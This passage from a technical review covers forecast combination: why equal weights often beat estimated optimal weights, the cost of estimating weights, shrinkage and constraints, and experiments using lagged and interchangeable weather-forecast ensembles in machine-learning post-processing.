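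Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices for small groups of members to see how large the gains from optimal weights typically are. They assumed that members' own noise had equal variances and no negative correlations, that the optimal weights were not negative, and that the shock had the same variance as a member's noise. Equal weights lost less than 5% in the great majority of draws. The assumptions roughly match what Elliott and Liao found among American professional forecasters of GDP, but exclude cases where one member is much more accurate than another, which is when weighting can help most.

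More members can make the choice of weights matter less. Elliott and Liao prove that equal and optimal weights have the same error in the limit as members are added, provided the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the members' own noise stays bounded. This condition means that no common component dominates the noise. Each added member also adds another weight to estimate.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

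For two members with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, let $w$ be the weight on the first, $w^*$ its optimal value and $V^*$ the smallest possible error variance. The error variance at any other fixed weight is

$$V(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_1-e_2).$$

The error variance curve is flat near the optimum, so small mistakes in the weight increase the variance very little. With uncorrelated errors of variance 1 and 1.5, the optimal weight on the first forecast is 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights are off by 0.1, and since $\mathrm{Var}(e_1-e_2)=2.5$, this adds $0.01\times2.5=0.025$, for a total of 0.625, about 4% above the minimum. An estimated weight does better than equal weights only if its root mean squared distance from 0.6 is less than 0.1.

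Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argued that estimated weights fail when the record is limited, because errors in the weights reduce accuracy more than optimal weights would improve it. They supported this with simulations and by reworking one of Stock and Watson's studies, where they judged the average's advantage too small to matter in practice.

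A regression shows how large the cost is. Because the weights sum to one, the outcome minus the last member's forecast equals a weighted sum of the differences between the other members and the last one, plus the combined error. That regression has $M-1$ coefficients, and its noise is the error of the best combination. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the extra error on new cases from estimating $p$ coefficients by least squares from $n$ cases:

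$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(E\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]\,E\big[X^\top X\big]\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $X$ holds the inputs from past cases. They prove that this is at least $\sigma^2p/n$ whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $Q$, a standard result gives $E[(X^\top X)^{-1}]=Q^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, and the cost becomes $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$. Setting $p=M-1$ and $n=T$, the number of past cases, gives

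$$\frac{\text{extra error}}{\text{best achievable error}}=\frac{M-1}{T-M}.$$

The formula requires the noise to be independent of the inputs. This holds when the errors are normal, because at the optimal weights the combined error has the same covariance with every member's error and therefore zero covariance with the difference between any two members.

Portfolio theory gives almost the same expression. An investor who wants the mix of stocks with the lowest variance solves the same problem, with returns in place of forecast errors. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna, 2025) puts the loss from estimating the covariances at about $n/(T-n)$ for $n$ stocks and $T$ observations when returns are normal.

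In the example, equal weights raise the expected squared error 4.2% above that of the best weights, and estimating the weight raises it by $1/(T-2)$, so the two methods are equally accurate at 26 cases. At that point the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is also the distance from one half to the optimum. With 24 members and 249 cases, or about 21 years of monthly forecasts, estimation raises the error by $23/225$, about 10%, so learning the weights helps only if equal weights are more than about 10% worse than the best ones.

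| Members | 50 cases | 100 cases | 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| 24 | 88.5% | 30.3% | 10.2% |
| 50 | no finite value | 98.0% | 24.5% |

A shared shock also means a forecaster needs more past cases before estimated weights are worth using. With error variances of 1 and 4, equal weights are so poor that four cases are enough. Adding the shock of variance 5 raises this to 15.

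Claeskens and colleagues combined two forecasts of a simulated time series, estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weight gave a 3–4% larger error variance than equal weights, which agrees with the formula's $1/28$, or 3.6%.

The formula assumes independent cases and a fixed $\Sigma$. Forecast errors from successive quarters of one recession are similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

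### Random weights and ignored covariances

Claeskens and colleagues start from the fact that an estimated weight is a random quantity, while the proof of optimality treats it as fixed. For forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$ the combination can be written as

$$wy_1+(1-w)y_2=\bar w y_1+(1-\bar w)y_2+(w-\bar w)(y_1-y_2),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average value of the estimated weight. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the last term adds $\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_1-y_2)$ to the error variance. If it is not, because the weight and the forecasts come from the same data, the combination can be biased even though both forecasts are right on average. The guarantee that the combination is at least as good as its best member then no longer holds. In their simulations the bias was negligible, so the added variance did nearly all the damage, as in Smith and Wallis's account.

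Both papers support the common advice to ignore the correlations between errors and weight each member by the inverse of its error variance. This requires fewer estimates and keeps every weight between 0 and 1. Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues show when it helps. The table gives the combination's error variance in three settings, each identified by the average estimated optimal weight on the first forecast.

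| Average estimated optimal weight | Equal weights | Inverse variances | Full optimal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.27 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.19 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

Using only the variances lost almost no accuracy when equal weights were nearly optimal, and it achieved most of the possible gain when they were far from optimal. But ignoring the correlations can do more harm when they are strong. A bound in the same paper implies that, for two forecasts whose errors correlate at $r$, inverse-variance weights computed from the true variances give an error variance at most $1/(1-r^2)$ times that of the optimal weights. This limit is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

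### Methods that do not fit the problem

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) argues that estimation error only partly explains why the simple average is hard to beat. It distinguishes *combining for adaptation*, where one member is about as good as any combination and the task is to find it, from *combining for improvement*, where a combination can beat every member. A method that suits one task may lose to the simple average on the other, and a study that picks the wrong method will report the average's success as a puzzle.

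In their example of adaptation, one forecast uses the only relevant predictor and the other is a historical average, so the best weight on the second is zero. In their example of improvement, the outcome is the sum of two independent predictors plus noise, and each forecast uses one of them. Equal weights are the best weights that sum to one, but they halve the predictable signal, while weights of 1 and 1 recover all of it. In simulations of this second example with 100 observations, unconstrained regression did well when the signal was strong but did worse than the average when it was weak.

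Searching for the best member also adds much less error than learning weights. Qian and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Yuhong Yang that, for $K$ forecasts and $T$ cases, the unavoidable extra error in trying to match the best member is of order $\log K/T$. For the best weighted average with non-negative weights, it is of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ exceeds $K^2$. With 10 forecasts and 200 cases, the second expression is about 13 times the first, though the constants in front of them may differ.

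Changing conditions make the problem worse, because weights that were optimal in the past may be wrong now. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose dynamics changed twice in 150 periods. Regression weights fitted to the whole history had 2.6% more error than the simple average. Fitting them to only the latest 20 periods removed the outdated cases but left so few that the error was 64% higher. Inverse-variance weights, which need less data, were 0.5% worse than the average when fitted to the whole history and 2% better when fitted to the same 20 periods.

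Researchers also tend to discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which makes the remaining forecasts similar and favours equal weights. In another simulation by Qian and colleagues, a method called AFTER, which weights forecasts by their past accuracy, had about 5% less error than the simple average when the pool was broad, but no real advantage when only the top 10% of models were kept. They also suspect, but do not measure, a publication bias in which researchers leave out the simple average when it does badly.

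Qian and colleagues' remedy is to treat the simple average as one more forecast. Their procedure computes the average, the AFTER combination and the regression, and weights the three by past accuracy. On American survey data, its error ranged from 10% below the simple average's to 3% above it, whereas the regression's error was 64% to 117% higher. They conclude that the methods which lose to the average are "not sophisticated enough".

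### Fitting the forecasts before the weights

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to estimating the models and the weights in separate steps. Forecasters usually fit each model by itself, then estimate the weights with the models held fixed. The alternative is to choose the models' parameters and the weights together to minimise the combination's error.

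Fitting models separately and then averaging their forecasts can be less accurate than fitting them together with equal weights. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, where both predictors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, and each model uses only one of them. Fitted separately, each model has a coefficient of 1.5, because its predictor captures part of the missing one's effect. The average of the two forecasts is $0.75(x_1+x_2)$, which has an error variance of 0.19. Fitted together with equal weights, both models have a coefficient of 2 and the average is exactly right. Each model's own error variance rises from 0.75 to 1, but the two errors cancel in the average.

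Frazier and colleagues argue that joint fitting beats equal weights in all but trivial cases. The argument relies on large-sample theory, and joint fitting is possible only for someone who controls the models. An analyst who receives forecasts from a panel of economists, for example, can't do it.

Frazier and colleagues also show that the usual test for comparing combinations rarely detects a real difference. Two combinations of the same forecasts differ only in their weights, and the error changes little near the optimal weights, so their scores are nearly equal. The test statistic then does not follow the normal distribution that researchers assume. In one simulation, the true optimal weight was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for evaluation, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time. A report of "no significant difference" is thus weak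 evidence that equal weights are as good as optimal ones. Low power cannot explain why the average often has the smaller error. Estimation error remains the better explanation for that.

### Between equal and optimal weights

Forecasters who estimate weights can limit how far the estimates stray by restricting the weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) describes five such restrictions and notes that researchers often choose among them arbitrarily.

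**No constraint** lets the regression choose any weights, and they can become arbitrarily large.

**Weights that sum to one** keep the combination right on average if every member is. They also make errors less likely to persist. If the weights sum to 0.9, part of the error is a tenth of the outcome itself, so a persistent outcome produces persistent errors. The constraint reduces accuracy when each member captures a different part of the signal, as in the example where the best weights were 1 and 1. It also rules out weights that sum to less than one, which are needed to damp noisy members.

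**Weights between 0 and 1** assume that every member contributes something useful. Highly correlated members often get negative weights without this constraint.

**Using both constraints**, so that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, is the most common choice, and equal weights and inverse-variance weights satisfy both automatically. Zou and colleagues, using a 2003 result by Jagannathan and Ma, show that imposing both constraints has the effect of shrinking the covariance matrix. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1.6, the constrained weights are 1 and 0. The unconstrained formula would give the same weights if the covariance were 1 and the larger variance 2.8. If the true variances and covariance are known, the constraints raise the error variance from 0.8 to 1. When they are estimated, the constraints may still help, because an extreme covariance in a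 short record often arises by chance.

**Squared weights that sum to one** belong to methods based on eigenvectors. Elliott and Liao note that they generally produce a biased combination.

Another approach is to move the estimated weights $\hat w$ part of the way towards equal weights:

$$w_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{M}\mathbf 1+(1-\lambda)\hat w ,$$

where $\lambda$ now runs from 0 to 1. The two-member example shows why a compromise works. At the break-even point of 26 cases, equal weights and estimated weights both have 4.2% more error than the best weights. The midpoint between them misses the optimum by half of each error, and since the two errors are unrelated, their squares add. The mean squared miss is $\tfrac14(0.01)+\tfrac14(0.01)=0.005$ instead of 0.01, and the excess error falls to 2.1%. The best $\lambda$ in general is the variance of the estimated weight divided by the sum of that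 variance and the squared distance between equal and optimal weights. A forecaster doesn't know this distance and has to estimate $\lambda$ too, which uses up some of the gain.

Feng and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ with Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, which also holds for unequal weights that sum to one. They tested the method on forecasts of American stock returns from 13 predictors between 1996 and 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, the estimated $\lambda$ was close to 1, and the blend beat a forecast of the historical average return even in cases where neither equal nor optimal weights did. At horizons of one and two years, a version of the optimal weights that corrects for bias and favours recent data did best. The gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024.

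Shrinkage towards equal weights has also been used in finance. Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021), in *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure*, analyse two such estimators for portfolios and warn that comparing methods by their raw variance on new data can mislead when there are many assets.

Equal weights for all members may be the wrong target if some are redundant. Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin's *partially egalitarian LASSO* sets some weights to zero and shrinks the rest towards equality, so in the limit it gives a simple average of the selected members. The LASSO is a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients, which makes some of them exactly zero.

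Elliott and Liao's theory gives a reason to expect this form to work. Under their assumptions, equal weights lose most in a case where the optimal weights drop some members and average the rest. Their method tries every subset of at least three members and averages the one with the lowest past error. They simulated eight members, 100 past cases and a best possible error of 1.50, reached by averaging two members whose noise was unrelated and dropping six near-copies. The subset method scored 1.53, regression weights 1.61 and the full average 1.73. When the best combination dropped only one of the eight members, the full average scored 1.16, the subset method 1.21 and the regression 1.23, because the estimation error from searching through subsets exceeded the gain from dropping a member.

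Forecasters can also get more cases by pooling data across places or series, which Wang and colleagues call cross-learning. If the same weights suit ten weather stations with independent errors, 249 cases become 2,490, and the error added by estimating weights for 24 members falls from 10% to under 1%. Neighbouring stations share much of their weather, so the real reduction is smaller, and if the best weights differ between stations, common weights will be slightly wrong at each. Instead of common weights, Bongiorno and colleagues use pooled data to train a neural network to shrink covariance matrices estimated from noisy data. The user then applies the usual formula to the result. They trained the network on a few hundred stocks and used it without retraining on 1,000, where it produced less variable portfolios from 2000 to 2024 than the best standard methods.

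### What carries over to neural networks

The formula for the error added by estimating weights does not carry over directly to neural networks. It describes least squares without a penalty, while neural networks often have more parameters than training cases and rely on penalties or early stopping. Rosset and Tibshirani show that a penalty can change the result even for linear models. With least squares, the variance of the predictions is at least as large on new inputs as on the training inputs, but under a heavy penalty on the size of the coefficients it can be smaller. Counting a network's parameters therefore does not give the error added by estimating them.

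The trade-off behind the formula still applies to neural networks. A network that receives 24 labelled members in fixed slots instead of their mean has 736 more coefficients in a first layer of 32 units, and the data must determine them or a penalty must keep them small. Errors that no member could have avoided limit the gain from any combiner, linear or not. A trained network, like a set of weights, becomes outdated when the members' behaviour changes.

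The condition for equal weights to be optimal applies only to linear combinations, so a network may still gain from using the spread or shape of an ensemble. A set network uses the same parameters for every member, so it does not have to estimate $M-1$ separate weights, but it still has to learn its nonlinear functions from the available cases.

Joint fitting is normal practice for networks that process each member and then average the results, since training adjusts both steps to reduce the error of the final forecast. A forecaster can also apply a form of shrinkage by building the network to output the ensemble mean plus a learned correction and penalising the size of the correction, so that with little data the forecast stays close to the mean.

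## Experiments with members that can be told apart

A member's identity can carry information, but a model needs data to learn how to use it. Orlova and colleagues tested this trade-off on a lagged ensemble, whose members differ in age. They posted the experiment in 2022 and published a revised version in a journal in 2024. In their main comparison, they trained the same models several times and changed only the inputs from the ensemble.

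### Forecasting a month from 24 forecasts of different ages

The models forecast the average temperature or rainfall of a calendar month at 3,274 locations across the continental United States, two weeks before the month begins. On 15 January, for example, they forecast February. Forecasts for two weeks to two months ahead are called *subseasonal*.

The ensemble comes from CFSv2, the climate model that the US Climate Prediction Center uses. The 24 members come from six start days, and the oldest are 25 days older than the newest. Orlova and colleagues always order the members by start time, so each input slot holds a forecast of the same age every month.

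The models also receive recent observations, such as humidity, air pressure and the target variable in earlier months. For rainfall, they get eight more numbers that summarise sea surface temperatures. Including the encoded coordinates of the location, there are 65 inputs for rainfall, 24 of which are ensemble members. The mean-only version replaces the 24 members with their average and keeps the other inputs.

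Orlova and colleagues trained on the 249 months from January 1985 to September 2005 and chose settings using the next 63 months, to December 2010. They tested on the 117 months from April 2011 to December 2020, which they did not look at until they had finished everything else. The training and validation forecasts are hindcasts, which a centre produces by running its model on past dates. The test forecasts were issued in real time.

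They compared four models:

- **Linear regression**, fitted separately at each location, so each fit has only 249 cases.
- **A random forest**, which averages many decision trees. One forest serves all locations and learns from about 815,000 combinations of month and place.
- **A U-Net**, a neural network designed for images. It takes every input as a map of the country and produces a map of the forecast, so it has 249 sets of maps to learn from.
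- **A stacked model**, a small neural network that turns the forecasts of the other three into one. To avoid rewarding models that had merely memorised their training data, Orlova and colleagues trained the three on half of the training months and the stacked model on their forecasts for the other half. They then retrained the three on all the months.

### The mean against all the members

The table gives mean squared errors on the test months for the stacked model and the random forest, in squared millimetres for rain and squared degrees for temperature.

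| What the model receives from the ensemble | Stacked, rain | Stacked, temperature | Forest, rain | Forest, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 2.28 | 3.43 | 2.36 | 3.57 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.26 | 3.30 | 2.32 | 3.56 |
| All members, shuffled each month | 2.25 | 3.47 | 2.29 | 3.65 |
| All members, sorted by value | 2.24 | 3.70 | 2.30 | 3.44 |
| All members, in their original order | 2.07 | 3.11 | 2.17 | 3.17 |

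With all members as input in their original order, the stacked model had 9% less error than with the mean alone, for both rain and temperature. The U-Net's error also fell, from 2.76 to 2.18 for rain and from 3.77 to 3.65 for temperature.

For temperature, most of the improvement over the raw ensemble came from learning to correct the mean. Using only the mean and the other inputs, the stacked model reduced the error from the uncorrected mean's 5.51 to 3.43, and adding the individual members lowered it by another 0.32. For rain, the uncorrected mean had a lower error (2.19) than the stacked model that received only the mean (2.28). The gain for rain is therefore smaller when measured against the uncorrected mean, with the error falling by about 5%, from 2.19 to 2.07.

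### Why linear regression gained nothing

Linear regression did slightly worse with all the members as inputs than with their mean (2.71 against 2.59 for rain, and 3.57 against 3.55 for temperature). Orlova and colleagues attribute this to the large variation among the members, which can make a linear fit worse.

With 249 months of data, the formula for the error added by estimating weights gives 4.2% for the mean-only temperature regression, which has 10 inputs, and 15.3% for the full one, which has 33. If the members held no information beyond their mean, the full regression should therefore have about 11% more error than the mean-only one. The calculation for rain, with 18 and 41 inputs, also gives 11%.

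The shuffled members provide a check on this figure. Shuffling removes any lasting difference between the slots, so a linear model gains nothing from 24 separate coefficients but still has to estimate them. The regression on shuffled members had 11% more error than the mean-only regression for temperature (3.95 against 3.55) and 10% more for rain (2.84 against 2.59). The close agreement with the formula is partly luck, since its assumptions hold only roughly here.

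With the members in their original order, the error rose by only 1% for temperature and 5% for rain. The members' identities therefore provided some useful information, but it reduced the error by no more than the extra coefficients increased it.

The rainfall figures for linear regression are less certain than the others. In an appendix, Orlova and colleagues list an error of 2.29 for the full regression without the location inputs and 2.71 with them. Those inputs never change at a given location, so they should make no difference to a model fitted to that location alone.

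### What shuffling and sorting remove

For the shuffling test, Orlova and colleagues put the 24 members in a new random order every month, using the same order at all locations. The models still received every value, so in principle they could compute the mean, the spread or the share of members above a threshold, but a value's position no longer indicated whether the forecast was fresh or old. For the sorting test, the researchers ordered the values at each location from lowest to highest, which also kept the whole distribution but removed the member labels.

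Without member labels, the stacked model's gain for rain fell from 0.21 to between 0.03 and 0.04. For temperature, the model did worse with shuffled or sorted members than with the mean alone. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying each member, which in this ensemble mainly means knowing when its forecast started.

The sorting test is not a fair test of the U-Net, or of the stacked model that depends on it, because each location was sorted separately. The first input might hold one member's forecast in one grid cell and another member's in the next, and the U-Net's temperature error rose to 6.51. The random forest doesn't have this problem because it processes one location at a time. With sorted members, it achieved about a third of its full gain for both temperature (0.13 of 0.40) and rain (0.06 of 0.19). The shape of the distribution may therefore have contributed to the gain,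 although the rain figure is close to the margin of error.

The standard deviation barely improved most models. The stacked model's temperature error fell from 3.43 to 3.30, but the three models that feed it each improved by at most 0.01 or got worse. Because the larger improvement appears only after the forecasts are combined, it is hard to attribute it to the standard deviation.

These tests may understate the value of the distribution, because a random forest splits its cases on one input at a time and needs many splits to approximate even an average of 24 shuffled numbers. A network built for unordered sets would not have this difficulty. The distribution was also a poor forecast of unusually high monthly values. Orlova and colleagues tested the 90th percentile of the raw members, and it had a larger error than the historical 90th percentile on a score designed for percentiles (0.642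 against 0.589 for temperature and 0.311 against 0.304 for rain).

### Could a fixed weighting by age have done the same?

Orlova and colleagues expected members with more recent starts to be more accurate. To test a simple version of the idea, they found the $k$ members with the best record at each location during training and averaged only those in the test period. No value of $k$ gave a significant improvement over the average of all 24 members.

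This result counts against the idea that a few members are always much better than the rest, but it is weaker evidence about weighting by age. Members were selected separately at each location from a limited record, so chance could easily determine which ones were chosen. The chosen members also received equal weights, and their average kept the climate model's systematic errors, which the learned models could correct.

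Weighting members by age can take a single parameter. If each start day gets 0.8 times the weight of the next newer one, the newest of the six days receives 27% of the total weight and the oldest 9%. Estimating this ratio from 249 months adds about 0.4% to the error, compared with about 10% for estimating 24 weights constrained only to sum to one.

Orlova and colleagues did not test a one-parameter rule whose weights decline smoothly with age. Their closest test is linear regression, which can represent any fixed weighting but has to estimate every coefficient separately. The results suggest that a simpler rule might have worked well. The shuffled and ordered regressions estimate the same number of coefficients, so estimation error roughly cancels in the comparison. Restoring the order lowered the error by 10% for temperature and 5% for rain. If a one-parameter rule could capture most of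 this, it would match the 9% that the stacked model gained for temperature, without a neural network. That is a rough inference from one test period, and the useful fixed weights may not decline smoothly with age. A direct test would give each model six averages, one for each start day, or a single average weighted by age.

*Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a rule of this kind. One part of the method averages forecasts from the last 1, 7, 14, 28 or 42 issue dates, choosing the number that had the lowest error over the previous three years, and then corrects the average for bias at each location. The averaged forecasts all have equal weight.

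In CFSv2 forecasts over the United States for 2018 to 2021, the full method raised the correlation between forecast and observed temperature departures from normal by 109% to 289%. The correlation started low, between 0.08 and 0.17. The full method also averages in two other models, one based on past averages for the time of year and one that uses recent observations. The reported gains are for all three parts together, so they don't show how much choosing the window contributed.

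### How far to trust the gain

Orlova and colleagues used a sign test to check whether the full ensemble improved the forecasts. At each location they counted the months in which the stacked model with all members came closer to the truth than the one with only the mean. If the two models were equally good, this count would be distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Because they ran 3,274 tests, they required a p-value below 0.05/3,274, or about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The smallest p-values were $1.7\times10^{-10}$ for rain and $4.4\times10^{-24}$ for temperature, from locations where the full-ensemble model was closer in 92 and 109 of the 117 test months, respectively.

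The test rejects the hypothesis that no location improves, which is much weaker than showing an improvement across the country. A model that did better at one location and worse at the other 3,273 could pass it. The test also treats successive months as independent.

The average errors in the table are better evidence of an overall gain, but their standard errors are probably too small. Orlova and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, calculated as if each location were an independent trial, but they warn that errors at neighbouring locations are correlated. The standard errors also do not measure how the result would change in another decade, and there is only one test period.

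Conditions changed between training and testing. In Texas, the ensemble mean's $R^2$ for temperature fell from 0.36 in the validation months to −1.55 in the test months. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 is the score for always forecasting the location's test-period average, which nobody knows in advance. The random forest's $R^2$ fell less, from 0.32 to −0.33. Orlova and colleagues suspect that the real-time forecasts have different biases from the hindcasts, and that the climate has shifted. Subtracting the bias measured in the test period, which a real forecaster could not do, raised the mean's $R^2$ in Texas to −0.20.

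The change reversed the ranking of the models. Linear regression had a lower temperature error than the random forest in the validation months (2.14 against 2.33) but a higher one in the test months (3.57 against 3.17). Some of the full ensemble's advantage may therefore come from handling changed biases better. The location where it did better in 109 of 117 months looks like such a case, because a model that does worse nearly every month probably has a persistent bias.

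For rainfall, the stacked model with all members reached an average $R^2$ of 0.02. A 9% reduction in error is progress on a problem this hard, but the forecast is barely better than predicting a constant.

A few of the published numbers also look wrong. The U-Net's temperature error rose to 4.61 with the mean and standard deviation and to 4.75 with shuffled members, yet the corresponding $R^2$ values, 0.19 and 0.29, are higher than any other model's. These $R^2$ values are probably missing minus signs, so the comparisons here use the squared errors.

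### The repeat with NASA's ensemble

Orlova and colleagues repeated the main forecasts with an 11-member ensemble from NASA, testing on the period from January 2011 to January 2018. Its members can be told apart because each comes from its own method, although some share a start date.

For rain, no learned model significantly beat the historical average, which had an error of 2.14. The stacked model had an error of 2.09 and the raw ensemble mean 2.13. For temperature, the stacked model had an error of 2.94, compared with 4.82 for the raw mean and 6.49 for the historical average. Linear regression on all the inputs had an error of 3.10, close to the random forest's 3.03. The regression has fewer weights to estimate with 11 members than with 24, which may be why it came closer to the forest here.

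The repeat supports using learned models for temperature, but it does not test the value of the individual members. Orlova and colleagues neither reported a version that received only the mean of the NASA ensemble nor repeated the shuffling and sorting tests.

### Severe storms a day ahead

An earlier experiment on a different problem favoured the mean. Loken, Clark and McGovern (2022), in *Comparing and Interpreting Differently Designed Random Forests for Next-Day Severe Weather Hazard*, trained random forests to forecast the probability of severe hail, wind and tornadoes 12 to 36 hours ahead on a grid of 80 km squares. Their data covered 653 days between April 2018 and May 2020. The ensemble had ten distinguishable members: five model configurations, each run twice, starting at midnight and 12 hours earlier.

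Loken and colleagues compared two kinds of random forest. One received 32 quantities, such as the strength of rotation in a storm's updraft, from each member at the grid square being forecast. The other received the ensemble mean of each quantity at that square and at its eight neighbours. Both had roughly 300 inputs. The forests with ensemble means were at least as good for all three hazards at every probability level tested, with the largest difference for wind. Loken and colleagues attribute this to the lower noise in the means. For example, the mean updraft rotation had a clearer relationship with the forecast probability than the rotation from any single member.

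The design does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the forest with means also received storm forecasts for neighbouring locations. To compensate, Loken and colleagues smoothed the storm variables in the other forest over about 120 km, but this is not the same as giving it the neighbouring values. The advantage of the means could come from averaging, from the neighbouring values or from both.

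The forests that used individual members as inputs learned to distinguish them. For all three hazards, members started at midnight influenced the probabilities more than those started earlier. For hail and wind, the two members from one configuration mattered noticeably more than the rest, though Loken and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

Two differences between the experiments can explain their different outcomes. The members' ages differ by only 12 hours in Loken and colleagues' ensemble, against 25 days in the CFSv2 ensemble, so knowing a member's age was probably less useful. Keeping the members separate also added about 32 inputs per member, compared with one in the subseasonal experiment, and most of them were noisy forecasts of where individual storms would form.

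### Subseasonal forecasting since then

Later subseasonal systems mostly use larger ensembles whose members are the same age. ECMWF issued 51 subseasonal forecasts twice a week until June 2023 and has issued 101 a day since. A forecaster with a hundred forecasts from today has less reason to add last month's, so age is no longer much use for telling the members apart.

Some recent networks still take in every member. One of them, PoET, corrects ECMWF's forecasts using *attention*, which lets the correction of one member depend on the values of all the others. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) adapts PoET to forecasts three and four weeks ahead. This version has about 27 million parameters and was trained on hindcasts with ten members. In 2024 it was more skilful than the ECMWF ensemble it corrects.

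Guan and colleagues' own method, *probabilistic bias correction*, uses a much simpler summary of the ensemble. It divides the historical range of each variable into five equally likely bands and records the share of members below each boundary. These shares give a rough outline of the distribution but don't record which member made which forecast. The method corrects the shares in two ways, once by subtracting the average error of past forecasts for the same time of year and once with a regression on the forecast, recent observations and the historical frequency. It then averages the two results to produce the final forecast.

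This correction improved PoET's output for every variable and lead time in 2024. The skill score is 0 for a forecast that always gives the historical frequencies and 1 for a perfect forecast. It rose by 68% to 98% for rain, from a base of 0.03 to 0.04, and by 5% to 7% for temperature, from a base of 0.16 to 0.19. A network that takes all the members as input can therefore leave errors that a few summary numbers can correct, though part of the gain comes from recent observations, which PoET did not use.

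The same team entered a real-time competition that ECMWF ran in autumn 2025 and finished first for all three variables at both lead times, ahead of 34 other teams. They had two versions, one that corrected the ECMWF ensemble directly and one that corrected PoET's output. Based on results from 2024, they used only the direct version for rain, only the PoET version for air pressure and an equal average of the two for temperature. Processing members with a large network thus helped for some variables and not for others.

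Unlike a model with 24 slots, which needs exactly 24 members, an attention network accepts any number, but it may behave differently when the number changes. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) examines this for weekly temperature forecasts from ECMWF. It compares a network that applies attention across nine members with one that applies it across lead times, and uses 100-member forecasts from 2018 to 2023 to assess sensitivity to ensemble size. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *QuantWeather*, use no outside ensemble and train a network to forecast the probabilities of rainfall amounts directly.

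None of these studies repeats the shuffling test on a lagged ensemble, and most of their members are interchangeable, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the gain from knowing a forecast's age. Guan and colleagues' method could average forecasts from several issue dates, as its predecessor did with up to 42, but they used only the latest date in every application.

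## Experiments with interchangeable members

The order of interchangeable members carries no information, so a combiner cannot benefit from it the way the subseasonal models of Orlova and colleagues did. It may still benefit from details of the ensemble's distribution, such as a long tail or two separate clusters, and from the relationships between variables within each member. To measure this benefit, researchers compare networks that take every member as input with methods that use only summary statistics.

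### EMOS and its neural successor

For temperature, EMOS usually predicts a normal distribution, with centre and variance

$$\mu=a+b\,\bar x,\qquad \sigma^2=c+d\,S^2 .$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct systematic errors in the mean, while $c$ and $d$ correct the spread, which is often too narrow. With the invented values $a=1$, $b=0.95$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1.2$, an ensemble with a mean of 10 °C and a variance of 1 becomes a normal distribution centred on 10.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1.3.

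Forecasters usually choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past cases. For a normal distribution this is quick, because the CRPS has an exact formula, which *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* states as

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

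where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Other variables need different distributions. Wind speed cannot be negative, so Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, use a normal distribution truncated at zero. Their ensemble has 50 members on a 9 km grid and 100 on a 36 km grid, and their model has one coefficient for each group's mean.

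Rasp and Lerch's neural network, the *distributional regression network* (DRN), outputs the centre and width of the distribution and is trained to minimise the CRPS, as in EMOS. Höhlein and colleagues' version takes as inputs the mean and standard deviation of the variable being forecast, the means of dozens of other forecast variables, the day of the year, and facts about the station such as its altitude. It also has a short list of numbers for each station, called an *embedding*, learned during training to capture local peculiarities. Höhlein and colleagues use one DRN for all stations but fit EMOS separately for each station and month, which leaves about 150 past cases per fit in their wind data.

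Extra variables can help even without a neural network. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), adding summary statistics of more weather variables to EMOS lowered the CRPS by around 5%, and adding spatial information lowered it by around another 5%.

### How a network reads an unordered set

A network for interchangeable members should give the same forecast whatever their order. Höhlein and colleagues tested two designs with this property, *set pooling* and the *set transformer*.

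Set pooling is the simple design from the first section, which processes each member separately, pools the results and passes them to a second network. With simple averaging as the pooling step, it computes the parameters $\theta$ of the forecast distribution as

$$\theta=\rho\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi(x_m)\right),$$

where $x_m$ holds everything that member $m$ forecasts for the station, $\phi$ is the first network, called the encoder, and $\rho$ is the second, called the decoder.

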